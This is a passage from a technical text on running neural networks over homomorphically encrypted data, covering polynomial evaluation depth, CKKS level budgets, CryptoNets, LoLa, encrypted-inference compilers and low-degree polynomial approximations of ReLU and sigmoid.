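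The *Paterson–Stockmeyer* method, published in 1973, needs only about $\sqrt{2d}$, plus a small logarithmic term. It adds a correction to each giant step before multiplying:

$$f(x) = (x^M + c(x))\,q(x) + r(x).$$

Here $x^M$ is a giant step, and $q$ and $r$ have about half the degree of $f$. The server splits them in the same way until only short blocks remain. The correction $c$ is a short block, so it needs no ciphertext multiplication. It covers coefficients that would otherwise need their own join, so each join handles about twice as many coefficients.

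Agulló-Domingo, Pascoe and colleagues (2026), in *High Throughput Meets Low Latency*, give formulas for the depth and the multiplications. The table applies them to the largest degree that fits each depth:

| Degree | Levels, Horner | Ciphertext multiplications, Horner | Levels, Paterson–Stockmeyer | Ciphertext multiplications, Paterson–Stockmeyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 13 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 27 | 27 | 26 | 5 | 10 |
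| 59 | 59 | 58 | 6 | 16 |
| 119 | 119 | 118 | 7 | 20 |
| 247 | 247 | 246 | 8 | 30 |
| 1,007 | 1,007 | 1,006 | 10 | 56 |

Evaluating a polynomial of degree $d$ this way always takes $\lceil \log_2 d \rceil$ levels or one more. A polynomial of degree 15, for example, takes five levels, while a scheme that minimizes depth would take four but use more multiplications.

Libraries usually replace the powers of $x$ with Chebyshev polynomials, because high powers make the arithmetic numerically unstable. The depth is the same, since $T_{2i} = 2T_i^2 - 1$ doubles the degree with one squaring. The blocks come out at different levels and scales, so the server has to align them before adding them. The widely used OpenFHE library did this with additional multiplications and rescalings. Agulló-Domingo and colleagues instead adjust the known coefficients so that each block comes out at the right level and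 scale. Together with related changes, this made evaluation 1.8 to 10.9 times faster on a single processor thread for degrees from 27 to 4,031. Kern and colleagues extended Paterson–Stockmeyer by letting every slot have its own coefficients, so a server can apply a different polynomial to each unit of a layer at the same time.

When one polynomial feeds into another, their degrees multiply but their depths add. The close approximation of ReLU used in several encrypted networks chains polynomials of degrees 15, 15 and 27, then multiplies the result by $x$. Ao and Boddeti (2023), in *AutoFHE*, count its depth as

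$$1 + \lceil \log_2 16 \rceil + \lceil \log_2 16 \rceil + \lceil \log_2 28 \rceil = 14.$$

The chain has a combined degree of 6,075. A single polynomial of that degree would also need 13 levels before the last multiplication, but it would take about 120 ciphertext multiplications by the Paterson–Stockmeyer estimate, while the chain takes about 30.

### Merging multiplications by known numbers

Multiplying by known weights uses a level in CKKS because the server encodes the weights with the scale $\Delta$ and has to rescale the product. A whole number that is the same in every slot needs no scale, so doubling a ciphertext uses no level. Multiplying by a mask of 0s and 1s does use one, because encoding different values in the slots usually produces fractional polynomial coefficients, which need the scale.

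The server can multiply by all the weights of a layer at the same depth, so a layer takes one level whether it has ten units or ten thousand. Two weighted sums in a row would take two, but the owner of the model can merge them before any data arrives:

$$W_2(W_1x + b_1) + b_2 = (W_2W_1)x + (W_2b_1 + b_2).$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weight matrices, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the added constants. The merged layer gives exactly the same result but can be much larger. For example, a layer that reduces 1,000 values to 10 and another that expands them back to 1,000 have 20,000 weights in total, while the merged layer has a million.

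*Batch normalization* is an easier case. Most deep image networks shift and rescale values this way after each convolution to keep training stable. Once training ends, the step only multiplies each value by a fixed number and adds another. If a convolution computes $0.4x_1 + 0.6x_2 + 0.1$ and batch normalization turns its output $z$ into $5z - 2$, a single convolution can compute $2x_1 + 3x_2 - 1.5$ instead. This saves a level without making the layer larger.

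Activation polynomials can also pass on a coefficient. A quadratic such as $0.25x^2 + 0.5x + 0.1$ takes two levels, one for $x^2$ and one for multiplying by 0.25. It can also be written as

$$0.25\,(x^2 + 2x + 0.4).$$

If the next layer's weights absorb the factor of 0.25, the activation only has to compute the part in brackets, which takes one level, the minimum for any nonlinear polynomial. The values in the slots are four times larger until the next layer, so the modulus must be large enough to hold them. Chielle and colleagues call this technique *weight redistribution*. They also apply it to mean pooling, where the server only adds the values and the next layer's weights absorb the division.

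Approximations of ReLU need a similar adjustment, since Chebyshev polynomials take inputs between −1 and 1. Dividing every activation's input by a bound $B$ could use a level each time. According to Ao and Boddeti, an earlier system called MPCNN avoids this by dividing the image by $B$ at the start and multiplying the values by $B$ in the last layer. This works because $\text{ReLU}(x/B) = \text{ReLU}(x)/B$, and MPCNN's approximation is close enough to ReLU for this to nearly hold.

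### Two networks counted

CryptoNets, the handwritten-digit classifier of Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues, has five layers when it makes predictions:

| Layer | Ciphertext multiplications in sequence | CKKS levels |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 0 | 1 |
| Square | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | 0 | 1 |
| Square | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **2** | **5** |

The middle weighted sum is several linear layers merged into one. The network needs five levels, which require $N = 16{,}384$. A designer who counted only ciphertext multiplications would expect to need two, which fit in $N = 8{,}192$ with 45-bit primes.

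ResNet-20 is a much deeper image classifier. It has 19 convolutions, each followed by batch normalization and a ReLU, then mean pooling and a final weighted sum. Chielle and colleagues counted its levels for activations of degree 4 and degree 2, with different amounts of merging. The last row of the table uses the same arithmetic for the 14-level approximation of ReLU:

| Version | Convolutions | Batch normalizations | Activations | Pooling | Final layer | Total |
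|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree-4 activation | 19 | 19 | 57 | 1 | 1 | 97 |
| Quadratic activation | 19 | 19 | 38 | 1 | 1 | 78 |
| Quadratic, batch normalization merged | 19 | 0 | 38 | 1 | 1 | 59 |
| Quadratic, leading coefficients and pooling divisor merged too | 19 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 1 | 39 |
| 14-level ReLU, batch normalization and pooling divisor merged | 19 | 0 | 266 | 0 | 1 | 286 |

These totals leave out the network's shortcuts, which carry a block's input past two convolutions and add it to their output. A shortcut contains at most one small convolution, so the path through the block is always deeper and determines the number of levels. Shortcuts do restrict merging, because a factor removed from one branch must also be removed from the other, or the server would add numbers on different scales.

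Masks can add levels. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning with Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Deep Neural Network*, ran ResNet-20 on encrypted images. Where the network halves the image size, they computed the convolution at full size and multiplied the result by a mask to keep only the values they needed. ResNet-20 halves the size twice on its main path, so the masks would add two levels. Chielle and colleagues avoid the masks by leaving gaps between the useful slots and arranging the next layer's weights to match, which wastes slots. Other designs use more levels. Ao and Boddeti count two levels in MPCNN for each convolution with its batch normalization. With that count and one level for pooling, the last total in the table rises from 286 to 306.

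With 45-bit primes, even 39 levels would need $N = 131{,}072$. Chielle and colleagues fit them into $N = 32{,}768$ by reducing the scale to 21 bits, which brings $Q$ down to 862 bits. They also build the modulus from 42-bit primes, so that an activation and the convolution after it share one rescaling. Rescaling then drops 20 primes instead of 39, although the multiplicative depth is still 39 and $Q$ is no smaller. Operations are faster because they process fewer primes, and results are more accurate because each rescaling adds a rounding error that matters more at such a small scale. With the key-switching factor included, the modulus reaches 906 bits, and the estimated security is about 124 bits instead of 128.

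No such adjustment would make 286 levels practical. With 45-bit primes, the modulus would have about 13,000 bits, nearly four times the limit for $N = 131{,}072$. If the limit keeps doubling with $N$, the network would need $N = 524{,}288$, and one fresh ciphertext would be about 2.4 GB. MPCNN therefore relies on bootstrapping. Each bootstrapping leaves it with 16 levels, just enough for one convolution with batch normalization and one ReLU.

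## CryptoNets: squares in place of ReLU

CryptoNets needs no bootstrapping because only two of its layers multiply encrypted numbers together. Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues built it for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits stored as 28-by-28-pixel images with gray levels from 0 to 255. They trained a nine-layer network on unencrypted images, then reduced it to five layers to run on encrypted ones.

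### From nine layers to five

| Layer | Training network | Outputs | Inference network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Convolution, 5-by-5 windows, 5 sets of weights | 845 | Kept |
| 2 | Square | 845 | Kept |
| 3 | Sum over 3-by-3 windows | 845 | Merged with 4, 5 and 6 |
| 4 | Convolution, 5-by-5 windows | 1,250 | Merged |
| 5 | Sum over 3-by-3 windows | 1,250 | Merged |
| 6 | Weighted sums of all inputs | 100 | Merged |
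| 7 | Square | 100 | Kept |
| 8 | Weighted sums of all inputs | 10 | Kept |
| 9 | Sigmoid | 10 | Dropped |

The first convolution moves its window two pixels at a time, which gives 13 positions in each direction. With five sets of weights, that makes 5 × 13 × 13 = 845 outputs. The CryptoNets paper also prints 835 and 865, but only 845 fits the layer's dimensions. *nGraph-HE* (2018), which presents a compiler for encrypted networks, also gives 845.

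Layers 3 and 5 stand in for max pooling. For numbers that are not negative, the maximum is the limit of a formula built from powers:

$$\max(x_1, \dots, x_k) = \lim_{d \to \infty} \left(x_1^d + \dots + x_k^d\right)^{1/d}.$$

For 3 and 4, the formula gives 7 with $d = 1$, 5 with $d = 2$ and about 4.02 with $d = 10$. Higher powers need more multiplications in a row, so CryptoNets uses $d = 1$, which is the sum. The sum of nine values is nine times their mean, and leaving out the division by nine avoids a fraction in a scheme that works with integers.

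Layers 3 to 6 contain no activation, so they merge into a single matrix with 100 rows and 845 columns, or 84,500 weights. The server would do much more work if it kept the layers separate. Chou, Beal and colleagues (2018), in *Faster CryptoNets*, count about 275,000 multiplications by weights in layers 4 and 6 alone.

The sigmoid is needed only during training, where it turns the ten scores into values between 0 and 1 to compare with the correct answers. The network's prediction is the digit with the highest score. Because the sigmoid is increasing, removing it doesn't change which score is highest, so the client can decrypt the scores and pick the largest.

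### Why the square

Xie and colleagues had proposed approximating a network's usual activations with low-degree polynomials. CryptoNets instead uses $z^2$ from the start of training, so the weights adapt to it. Because $z^2$ is not approximating another function, there is no approximation error and no interval outside which an approximation would break down.

The square also takes less computation than a quadratic fitted to ReLU. Both need one ciphertext multiplication, but the fitted quadratic also has fractional coefficients and a linear term, which add work. In the first activation layer, Chou and colleagues count 845 operations for the square and 5,070 for the quadratic they used instead.

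Njungle and Kinsy (2025), in *Activate Me!*, object that squaring discards the sign of its input, since 3 and −3 both become 9. A layer with enough units can get around this, because

$$(z + 1)^2 - (z - 1)^2 = 4z.$$

Two squaring units with different added constants preserve $z$, including its sign. Similarly, squares and weighted sums can multiply any two values, because $(x + y)^2 - (x - y)^2 = 4xy$.

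The CryptoNets paper cites *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014), which proves that networks of squaring units with a depth of roughly $T \log T$ can carry out any computation that a standard model of a computer completes in $T$ steps. It also proves that such networks of a fixed depth can be trained in polynomial time, by treating the whole network as one polynomial and fitting its coefficients directly. This guarantee is of little practical help for CryptoNets, where each digit's score is a polynomial of degree 4 in 784 pixel values and can have about 16 billion coefficients. CryptoNets instead uses ordinary gradient descent to train a network that has only about 86,000 weights after merging.

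Squares also make gradient descent harder, and Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues warned that the problem gets worse in deeper networks. Training sends an error signal backward through the network and multiplies it by the derivative of each activation. The derivative of ReLU is 0 or 1, but the derivative of $z^2$ is $2z$, which is unbounded. Three squarings in a row turn $z$ into $z^8$, whose derivative at $z = 10$ is 80 million. A signal that large changes the weights so much that training can fail.

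Later experiments support the warning. Chou and colleagues trained a close variant of the CryptoNets network three times with each activation, without encryption. On MNIST, the square averaged 99.17% accuracy and ReLU 99.13%, well within the variation between runs, but they had to cap the size of the gradients when they used the square. They then trained a larger network, with three activation layers, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten categories. ReLU reached 86.76% and the square only 59.88%. The network with squares did no better on its training images, so overfitting was not the cause.

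Njungle and Kinsy classified encrypted digits with 99.4% accuracy using square activations in LeNet-5, another small network, though they tested only 750 images. They could not train ResNet-20 with square activations because the gradients exploded. Other quadratics can work in a network that deep, but they need special training methods.

### Five small moduli instead of one large one

CryptoNets uses the YASHE encryption scheme, in which researchers later found weaknesses. Like BFV, YASHE does exact integer arithmetic and has a noise limit.

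The scale factors in the pixels and weights therefore build up here too. Suppose that the pixels and all the weights have a scale of $2^5$, enough for about five binary digits after the point. The scale then grows as follows:

| After | Scale |
|---|---|
| Convolution | $2^{10}$ |
| First square | $2^{20}$ |
| Merged weighted sum | $2^{25}$ |
| Second square | $2^{50}$ |
| Output layer | $2^{55}$ |

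The values themselves need more room on top of the scale. Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues allowed for numbers up to $2^{80}$.

A single 80-bit $t$ would leave too little room for noise. The modulus $Q$ in CryptoNets has 191 bits, so the noise limit of $Q/(2t)$ would be about 110 bits. With the BFV settings described earlier, each multiplication uses about 34 bits of room for a 16-bit $t$ and would use about 98 bits for an 80-bit $t$. The two squarings would therefore need about 196 bits.

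The *Chinese remainder theorem* makes it possible to use smaller moduli, because a whole number within a certain range is determined by its remainders after division by several different primes. For example, the primes 7 and 11 have a product of 77, so their remainders identify any number from 0 to 76. The number 8 has remainders 1 and 8. Squaring each one gives 1 modulo 7 and 64 modulo 11, which reduces to 9. The only number from 0 to 76 with remainders 1 and 9 is 64, which is 8 squared.

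CryptoNets uses five plaintext moduli in this way. They can be as short as 16 or 17 bits, since only their product has to exceed $2^{80}$. For example, the primes 40,961, 65,537, 114,689, 147,457 and 188,417 have a product of about $2^{83}$. The client encrypts each set of remainders separately, and the server runs the whole network once for each modulus. The client decrypts five remainders for each score and combines them. *Towards the AlexNet Moment for Homomorphic Encryption* (2018) describes the same technique in a later system that runs on graphics cards.

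### 4,096 images at once

The ring dimension $N$ is 4,096, so every plaintext is a polynomial with 4,096 coefficients. CryptoNets uses the Chinese remainder theorem again, this time for polynomials, to divide each plaintext into slots.

A polynomial is determined by its remainders after division by several simpler polynomials. Dividing by $x - r$ leaves a remainder equal to the polynomial's value at $r$. Take $N = 2$ and $t = 5$. Modulo 5,

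$$x^2 + 1 = (x - 2)(x - 3),$$

so a polynomial in this ring has two slots, its value at 2 and its value at 3. Multiplying two polynomials multiplies the values in each slot:

| | Polynomial | Slot 1 ($x = 2$) | Slot 2 ($x = 3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First factor | $3x$ | 1 | 4 |
| Second factor | $3x + 2$ | 3 | 1 |
| Product | $x + 1$ | 3 | 4 |

The product is $9x^2 + 6x$, which reduces to $x + 1$ because $x^2 = -1$ and all coefficients are taken modulo 5. With $N = 4{,}096$, there are 4,096 slots if $t$ is a prime that is one more than a multiple of 8,192. All five primes in the example above meet this condition.

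Each of the 4,096 slots holds a value from a different image. A weight is the same for every image, so the server can encode it as a single constant. Multiplying by a constant only rescales the ciphertext's coefficients, which is much faster than multiplying two full polynomials.

The client sends one ciphertext per modulus for each of the 784 pixel positions, or 784 × 5 = 3,920 ciphertexts. A YASHE ciphertext is a single polynomial instead of a pair. Its 4,096 coefficients take 24 bytes each, or 96 KB in total, so the upload is 367.5 MB. The reply contains ten scores and takes about 4.7 MB.

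These parameters would not meet current guidelines. The 2024 limits allow a modulus of at most 106 bits for $N = 4{,}096$, so a 191-bit $Q$ would need $N = 8{,}192$.

### Accuracy and speed

The network mislabeled 105 of 10,000 test images, an accuracy of 98.95%. The scheme's arithmetic is exact, so encryption adds no errors as long as the noise and the integers stay within their limits.

One batch took 250 seconds on a single PC. The last column below divides each layer's time by its number of main operations:

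| Layer | Main operations | Time | Time per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | About 21,000 multiplications by weights | 30 s | 1.4 ms |
| First square | 845 squarings | 81 s | 96 ms |
| Merged weighted sum | 84,500 multiplications by weights | 127 s | 1.5 ms |
| Second square | 100 squarings | 10 s | 100 ms |
| Output layer | 1,000 multiplications by weights | 1.6 s | 1.6 ms |

A squaring takes about 65 times as long as a multiplication by a weight, but there are so many weights that the weighted sums still take almost two-thirds of the total time. Merging the middle layers reduced their share of that time to 127 seconds. The 275,000 multiplications in the separate layers would have taken about 410 seconds, at 1.5 milliseconds each.

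For a single image, the server still receives 3,920 ciphertexts and performs every operation in the table on all 4,096 slots:

| | One image | 4,096 images |
|---|---|---|
| Server time | 250 s | 250 s |
| Server time per image | 250 s | 0.06 s |
| Upload per image | 367.5 MB | 92 KB |
| Predictions per hour | 14 | 58,982 |

An unencrypted image takes 784 bytes. Encryption makes the data about 120 times larger for a full batch and almost 500,000 times larger for a batch of one. The hourly figures include only the server's time. The client also spends 44.5 seconds encoding and encrypting a full batch, and 3 seconds decrypting the results.

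Some later papers give different figures for CryptoNets because they rely on a technical report that Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues released in February 2016, four months before the conference paper:

| | Technical report | Conference paper |
|---|---|---|
| Images per batch | 8,192 | 4,096 |
| Server time per batch | 570 s | 250 s |
| Predictions per hour | 51,739 | 58,982 |
| Upload | 588 MB | 367.5 MB |
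| Encoding and encryption | 122 s | 44.5 s |
| Decryption | 5 s | 3 s |

The 588 MB upload is exactly the size that $N = 8{,}192$, 48-byte coefficients and two plaintext moduli would produce. Halving both $N$ and the coefficient size made each ciphertext four times smaller, which more than made up for running the network five times instead of two. The wait fell by more than half, but throughput rose by only 14% because each batch held half as many images.

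*Cryptotree* (2020), which runs decision-tree models on encrypted data, quotes the 570 seconds. *CryptoDL* (2017) uses batches of 8,192 to match the technical report. Brutzkus and colleagues obtained the 205-second latency mentioned earlier by rerunning the original program on a different machine.

Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues expected graphics cards and other specialized chips to improve latency and throughput, and hoped that more efficient encodings would allow smaller parameters. With their encoding, memory becomes a problem in wider networks, even at the same depth, because every unit needs its own set of ciphertexts. The 845 outputs of the first layer take up about 400 MB, and a layer with 100 times as many would need about 40 GB.

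## Faster encrypted inference on shallow networks

CryptoNets takes minutes to classify a single image because it gives every pixel its own ciphertexts. Later researchers kept the shallow networks and looked for faster ways to compute them. In 2019, Brutzkus and colleagues built LoLa (Low-Latency CryptoNets), which runs the same digit-recognition network but packs whole layers into single ciphertexts.

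### A whole layer in one ciphertext

When one ciphertext holds a whole layer, a single multiplication squares every value. Weighted sums become harder, because the rotate-and-add method from the earlier dot product with (3, 1, 4, 2) produces only one unit's sum at a time. LoLa computes several sums at once by storing copies of the input side by side, a layout Brutzkus and colleagues call the *stacked* representation.

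Suppose a ciphertext has eight slots and holds the same four numbers twice. One unit has weights (2, 5, 1, 3) and another has weights (1, 2, 1, 4):

| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked input | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Multiply by both sets of weights | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Add a copy rotated by one place | 14 | 11 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
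| Add a copy rotated by two places | 20 | 23 | 23 | **21** | 18 | 15 | 15 | **17** |

After one multiplication and two rotations, slot 4 holds the first unit's sum and slot 8 holds the second's. The other slots hold mixtures of the two sums, and the server has to mask out those slots before it can add this ciphertext to another one.

LoLa avoids rotations in the convolution by having the client arrange the pixels in advance. The network's 5-by-5 window covers 13 × 13 = 169 positions. The client sends 25 ciphertexts, one for each place in the window. One holds the top-left pixel of all 169 windows, another holds the pixel to its right, and so on. The server multiplies each ciphertext by the weight for that place and adds the 25 results. Because the windows overlap, the client sends many pixels more than once, but the repeated pixels fill slots that would otherwise be empty.

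The convolution has five sets of weights, so it produces five ciphertexts with 169 values each. The server joins them into one ciphertext with 845 values and squares it. It then makes eight copies of the result, each padded to 1,024 slots, and computes the next layer's 100 units eight at a time, in 13 rounds. It joins those results, squares them and computes the ten scores one by one.

| Step | CryptoNets | LoLa |
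|---|---|---|
| Input | 784 ciphertexts | 25 ciphertexts |
| Convolution | 21,125 multiplications by weights | 125 multiplications by weights, 4 rotations |
| First square | 845 squarings | 1 squaring |
| Merged weighted sum | 84,500 multiplications by weights | 13 multiplications by weights, about 150 rotations |
| Second square | 100 squarings | 1 squaring |
| Output layer | 1,000 multiplications by weights | 10 multiplications by weights, about 130 rotations |

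These counts are for one plaintext modulus and leave out masks. They exaggerate LoLa's advantage because its rotations need key switching and its last two weighted sums multiply by a different weight in each slot, which takes longer than multiplying by a constant.

### How much the packing saved

Brutzkus and colleagues timed both methods on a rented virtual machine with eight processor cores:

| Program | Time | Accuracy |
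|---|---|---|
| CryptoNets, original program | 205 s | 98.95% |
| CryptoNets, reimplemented | 24.8 s | 98.95% |
| LoLa-Dense | 7.2 s | 98.95% |
| LoLa | 2.2 s | 98.95% |
| LoLa-Small | 0.29 s | 96.92% |

LoLa is 93 times faster than the original CryptoNets program. A factor of about 8 comes from the reimplementation, which keeps CryptoNets' packing but uses a newer version of SEAL, Microsoft's homomorphic encryption library, with better memory management and several processor threads. The reimplementation also replaces the weakened YASHE scheme with BFV at 128-bit security. LoLa's new packing accounts for the remaining factor of 11.

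In LoLa-Dense, the client sends the image as a single ciphertext, and the server uses masks to extract the 25 arrangements of pixels. This shrinks the upload but adds five seconds of server time. LoLa-Small has only one squaring layer, which makes it faster but less accurate.

LoLa's advantage disappears when there are many images. *nGraph-HE2* (2019), a paper on a compiler for encrypted networks, notes that latency with this kind of packing grows in proportion to the number of images. LoLa takes 2.2 seconds per image, so 12 images would take about 26 seconds, while the reimplemented CryptoNets can process thousands in 24.8 seconds. Even the original CryptoNets can make 59,000 predictions an hour, compared with about 1,600 for LoLa.

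### Wider networks and simpler weights

LoLa's packing also saves memory, which makes wider networks possible. For the color photographs of CIFAR-10, Brutzkus and colleagues used a network with two squaring layers of 16,268 and 4,075 units. They estimated that this network would need hundreds of gigabytes with CryptoNets' packing. LoLa needed 12 GB and classified an image in 730 seconds, with 74.1% accuracy.

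The weighted sum between the two squaring layers took 711 of those seconds. The first layer's 16,268 values almost fill the 16,384 slots of a ciphertext, so there is no room for stacked copies and the server has to compute the 4,075 units one at a time. Each unit takes 14 rotations, so all of them take about 57,000, and the server repeats these for each of three plaintext moduli.

In *Faster CryptoNets*, Chou and colleagues instead removed the least important weights from a digit-recognition network during training, a technique called *pruning*. This left between 6% and 15% of the weights in each layer. The pruned network needed about 24,000 multiplications by weights, compared with 297,000 in the unmerged CryptoNets network.

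Chou and colleagues then rounded the remaining weights to powers of two, retraining the network in stages so that it could adjust. They encode a whole number by using its binary digits as the coefficients of a polynomial, so 5, or 101 in binary, becomes $x^2 + 1$, and 8, or 1000, becomes $x^3$. Setting $x = 2$ recovers the number. A power of two always has just one term, so the server can multiply by a rounded weight without a full polynomial multiplication. Multiplying a ciphertext by $x^3$, for example, only moves its coefficients three places and flips the sign of those that wrap around. But each number takes up a whole ciphertext, and Chou and colleagues processed only one image at a time.

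They tested the two changes separately and together:

| Version | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned only | 104.7 s | 98.73% |
| Rounded only | 162.5 s | 99.06% |
| Pruned and rounded | 45.7 s | 98.71% |

The times appear to include about 6.6 seconds of encryption, since Chou and colleagues report a server time of 39.1 seconds for the combined version. They call this 6.4 times faster than CryptoNets, but their baseline is the 250 seconds that Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues measured on an older machine with older software. The reimplementation by Brutzkus and colleagues took 24.8 seconds without pruning, using almost the same version of SEAL. The machines differ here too, but newer software probably explains a good part of the 6.4-fold gain.

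On CIFAR-10, Chou and colleagues reached 76.7% accuracy with a deeper network of eight convolutions and three activation layers. Pruning and rounding cut its operations from 6.5 billion to about 610 million. One image still took 22,372 seconds, or more than six hours, on a machine with 96 virtual processors. LoLa was 30 times faster but 2.6 percentage points less accurate.

### Graphics cards and compilers

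*Towards the AlexNet Moment for Homomorphic Encryption* kept CryptoNets' packing and moved the computation to GPUs. Its digit network, HCNN, uses 4-bit weights, which keep the integers small enough for a single 43-bit plaintext modulus. With identical parameters, one batch took 740 seconds on a CPU and 5.3 seconds on a GPU. The fastest setting took 5.16 seconds for 8,192 images but offered only 82-bit security. Doubling $N$ raised the security estimate to 175 bits and added about half a second.

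HCNN reached 77.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its reported time of 304 seconds on four graphics cards covers only one of the ten plaintext moduli the network needs. The server would need ten such machines running at once to finish in that time, or about 51 minutes on one.

Other researchers wrote compilers that turn an ordinary neural network into a sequence of operations on encrypted data. With *nGraph-HE*, a developer could run a model from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, on encrypted data by changing one line of code. *nGraph-HE* uses CryptoNets' packing and took 16.7 seconds to run the CryptoNets network in CKKS, whether the batch held one image or 4,096. The developer still had to choose the encryption parameters.

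*CHET* (Dathathri, Saarikivi and colleagues, 2018) automated that choice. Its compiler runs through the network without encryption and adds up how much of the modulus it would use, then picks $Q$ and an $N$ large enough for security. It also estimates the running time of several packings and chooses the fastest, which is hard to guess by hand. For a medium-sized digit network, putting several channels (the outputs of different sets of convolution weights) into each ciphertext was the slowest of four options. It took 91 seconds, compared with 51 for the best. The same packing was the fastest for an image classifier from an industry partner.

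CHET also chooses the rotation keys. Each rotation distance needs its own key, and the library CHET used made keys only for powers of two by default, so rotating by seven places took three rotations (by four, two and one). CHET finds the distances a network uses and has the client make keys for exactly those. This cut the time for its largest network, a CIFAR-10 classifier with ten convolutions, from 2,648 seconds to 1,342. With all its optimizations, CHET ran the industry partner's network in 312 seconds, compared with 2,413 for a hand-written version.

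*EVA* (2019) improved the placement of rescalings. CHET relied on experts to place them within each type of layer, while EVA analyzes the whole program and delays a rescaling until it can divide by a full 60-bit prime without losing the required precision. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, this cut the modulus from 1,740 bits to 1,225. On the same 56-core machine, CHET took 345 seconds to run the classifier and EVA took 73. Across five networks, EVA was 5.3 times faster on average. Better placement accounted for a factor of about 2.3, and running more operations in parallel for the rest.

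*EVA* also compares its 73 seconds and 79.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with LoLa's published 730 seconds and 74.1%. However, EVA had 56 cores to LoLa's eight and used CKKS instead of BFV, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the compiler itself helped. Later compilers, such as HEIR, automate similar choices.

### Leaving the deep layers to the client

None of these methods removes the depth limit. Brutzkus and colleagues proposed working around it by having the client run most of the network on its own unencrypted data. Many image classifiers reuse the early layers of a public network and train only the last layer or two for their specific task. The early layers turn a picture into a list of general-purpose *features*, which the client can compute itself and then encrypt.

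One test used CalTech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 categories. The client ran the convolutional layers of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, and encrypted the resulting 4,096 features in a single ciphertext. The server then computed one weighted sum for each category. This took 0.16 seconds, and the class-balanced accuracy was 81.6%. The encrypted part has no activation, so its depth doesn't depend on the depth of the public network that the client runs.

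This approach doesn't help a client whose device is too weak to run the model, because the client still does most of the computation. It is also unsuitable when the valuable part of the model is in the early layers, because the server's owner would have to share them with the client. The method suits a case that Brutzkus and colleagues describe, in which a medical institution has trained a small classifier on features of private X-rays. The institution can offer predictions without revealing its classifier to clients or seeing their images.

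General-purpose features can also be less accurate than features trained for the task. Chou and colleagues tried a similar split on retinal photographs to detect an eye disease caused by diabetes. The client ran most of a ResNet trained on everyday pictures, and the server ran the last block, which had three convolutions and three activations. Accuracy was 69.9%, compared with 80.6% for an unencrypted ResNet trained throughout on retinal images.

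Training the client's layers on the retinal images too would improve accuracy, but those layers could then leak information about the patients in the training data. Chou and colleagues therefore trained them with *differential privacy*, which adds noise during training to limit what anyone could learn about a single patient. Accuracy rose to 76.5%. The encrypted part took 1,590 seconds, and the client had to upload 789 GB for one image because each of the 100,352 features needed its own ciphertext for each of 15 plaintext moduli. With suitable moduli and 8,192 features in each ciphertext, the upload would be about 100 MB.

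*nGraph-HE2* leaves only the activations to the client, much like the 2007 protocol of Orlandi and colleagues. Xie and colleagues objected that the earlier protocol gives the client too much work and leaks information about the model, and both objections still apply. But the client sends back fresh ciphertexts with all their levels restored, so the number of levels doesn't limit the network's depth. The server never multiplies two ciphertexts, so it can also process twice as many images at once. A CKKS slot can hold a complex number $a + bi$, with $a$ from one image and $b$ from another. Multiplying by a real weight $w$ gives $wa + wbi$, which keeps the two values separate, but squaring would mix them, since $(a + bi)^2 = a^2 - b^2 + 2abi$.

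## Fitting ReLU and sigmoid with low-degree polynomials

CryptoNets uses the square function as its activation, while many later systems approximate ReLU or the sigmoid with a polynomial. The approximation is close only on a limited range of inputs, called the *approximation interval*. Its error depends on the polynomial's degree, the width of the interval and the smoothness of the original function.

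### What each method minimizes

A *Taylor series* matches a function's value and derivatives at a single point. Around zero, the sigmoid's series begins

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} = \frac12 + \frac{x}{4} - \frac{x^3}{48} + \frac{x^5}{480} - \dots$$

The table compares the cubic part of this series with $0.5 + 0.2145x - 0.00623x^3$, the cubic with the smallest worst-case error on $[-4, 4]$:

| Input | Sigmoid | Taylor cubic | Cubic fitted on $[-4, 4]$ |
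|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.729 | 0.708 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.833 | 0.879 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.688 | 0.975 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.167 | 0.959 |

The Taylor cubic is better near zero but fails badly by an input of 4. Adding terms makes it worse there, giving 2.30 at degree 5 and −1.15 at degree 7, because the series converges only for inputs between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. ReLU has no Taylor series at zero because it has no derivative there.

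*Least squares* works on a whole interval. It minimizes the squared error, added up over all inputs:

$$\int_{-r}^{r} w(x)\,\bigl(f(x) - p(x)\bigr)^2\,dx.$$

The weight $w$ sets how much each input counts in the fit. A larger weight near zero suits a network whose values cluster there. The fit is accurate on average but can be poor at a few inputs.

*Chebyshev approximation* is least squares with the weight $1/\sqrt{1-(x/r)^2}$, which emphasizes the ends of the interval. It builds the fit from the Chebyshev polynomials, defined by $T_k(\cos\theta) = \cos k\theta$. Software often gets a very similar result by passing a polynomial through the function's values at a fixed set of points.

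A *minimax* polynomial has the smallest possible worst-case error on the interval. For ReLU on $[-1, 1]$, the best quadratics by these criteria are:

| Method | Quadratic | Root-mean-square error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, equal weights | $0.469x^2 + 0.5x + 0.094$ | 0.036 | 0.094 |
| Chebyshev | $0.424x^2 + 0.5x + 0.106$ | 0.039 | 0.106 |
| Minimax | $0.5x^2 + 0.5x + 0.0625$ | 0.043 | 0.0625 |

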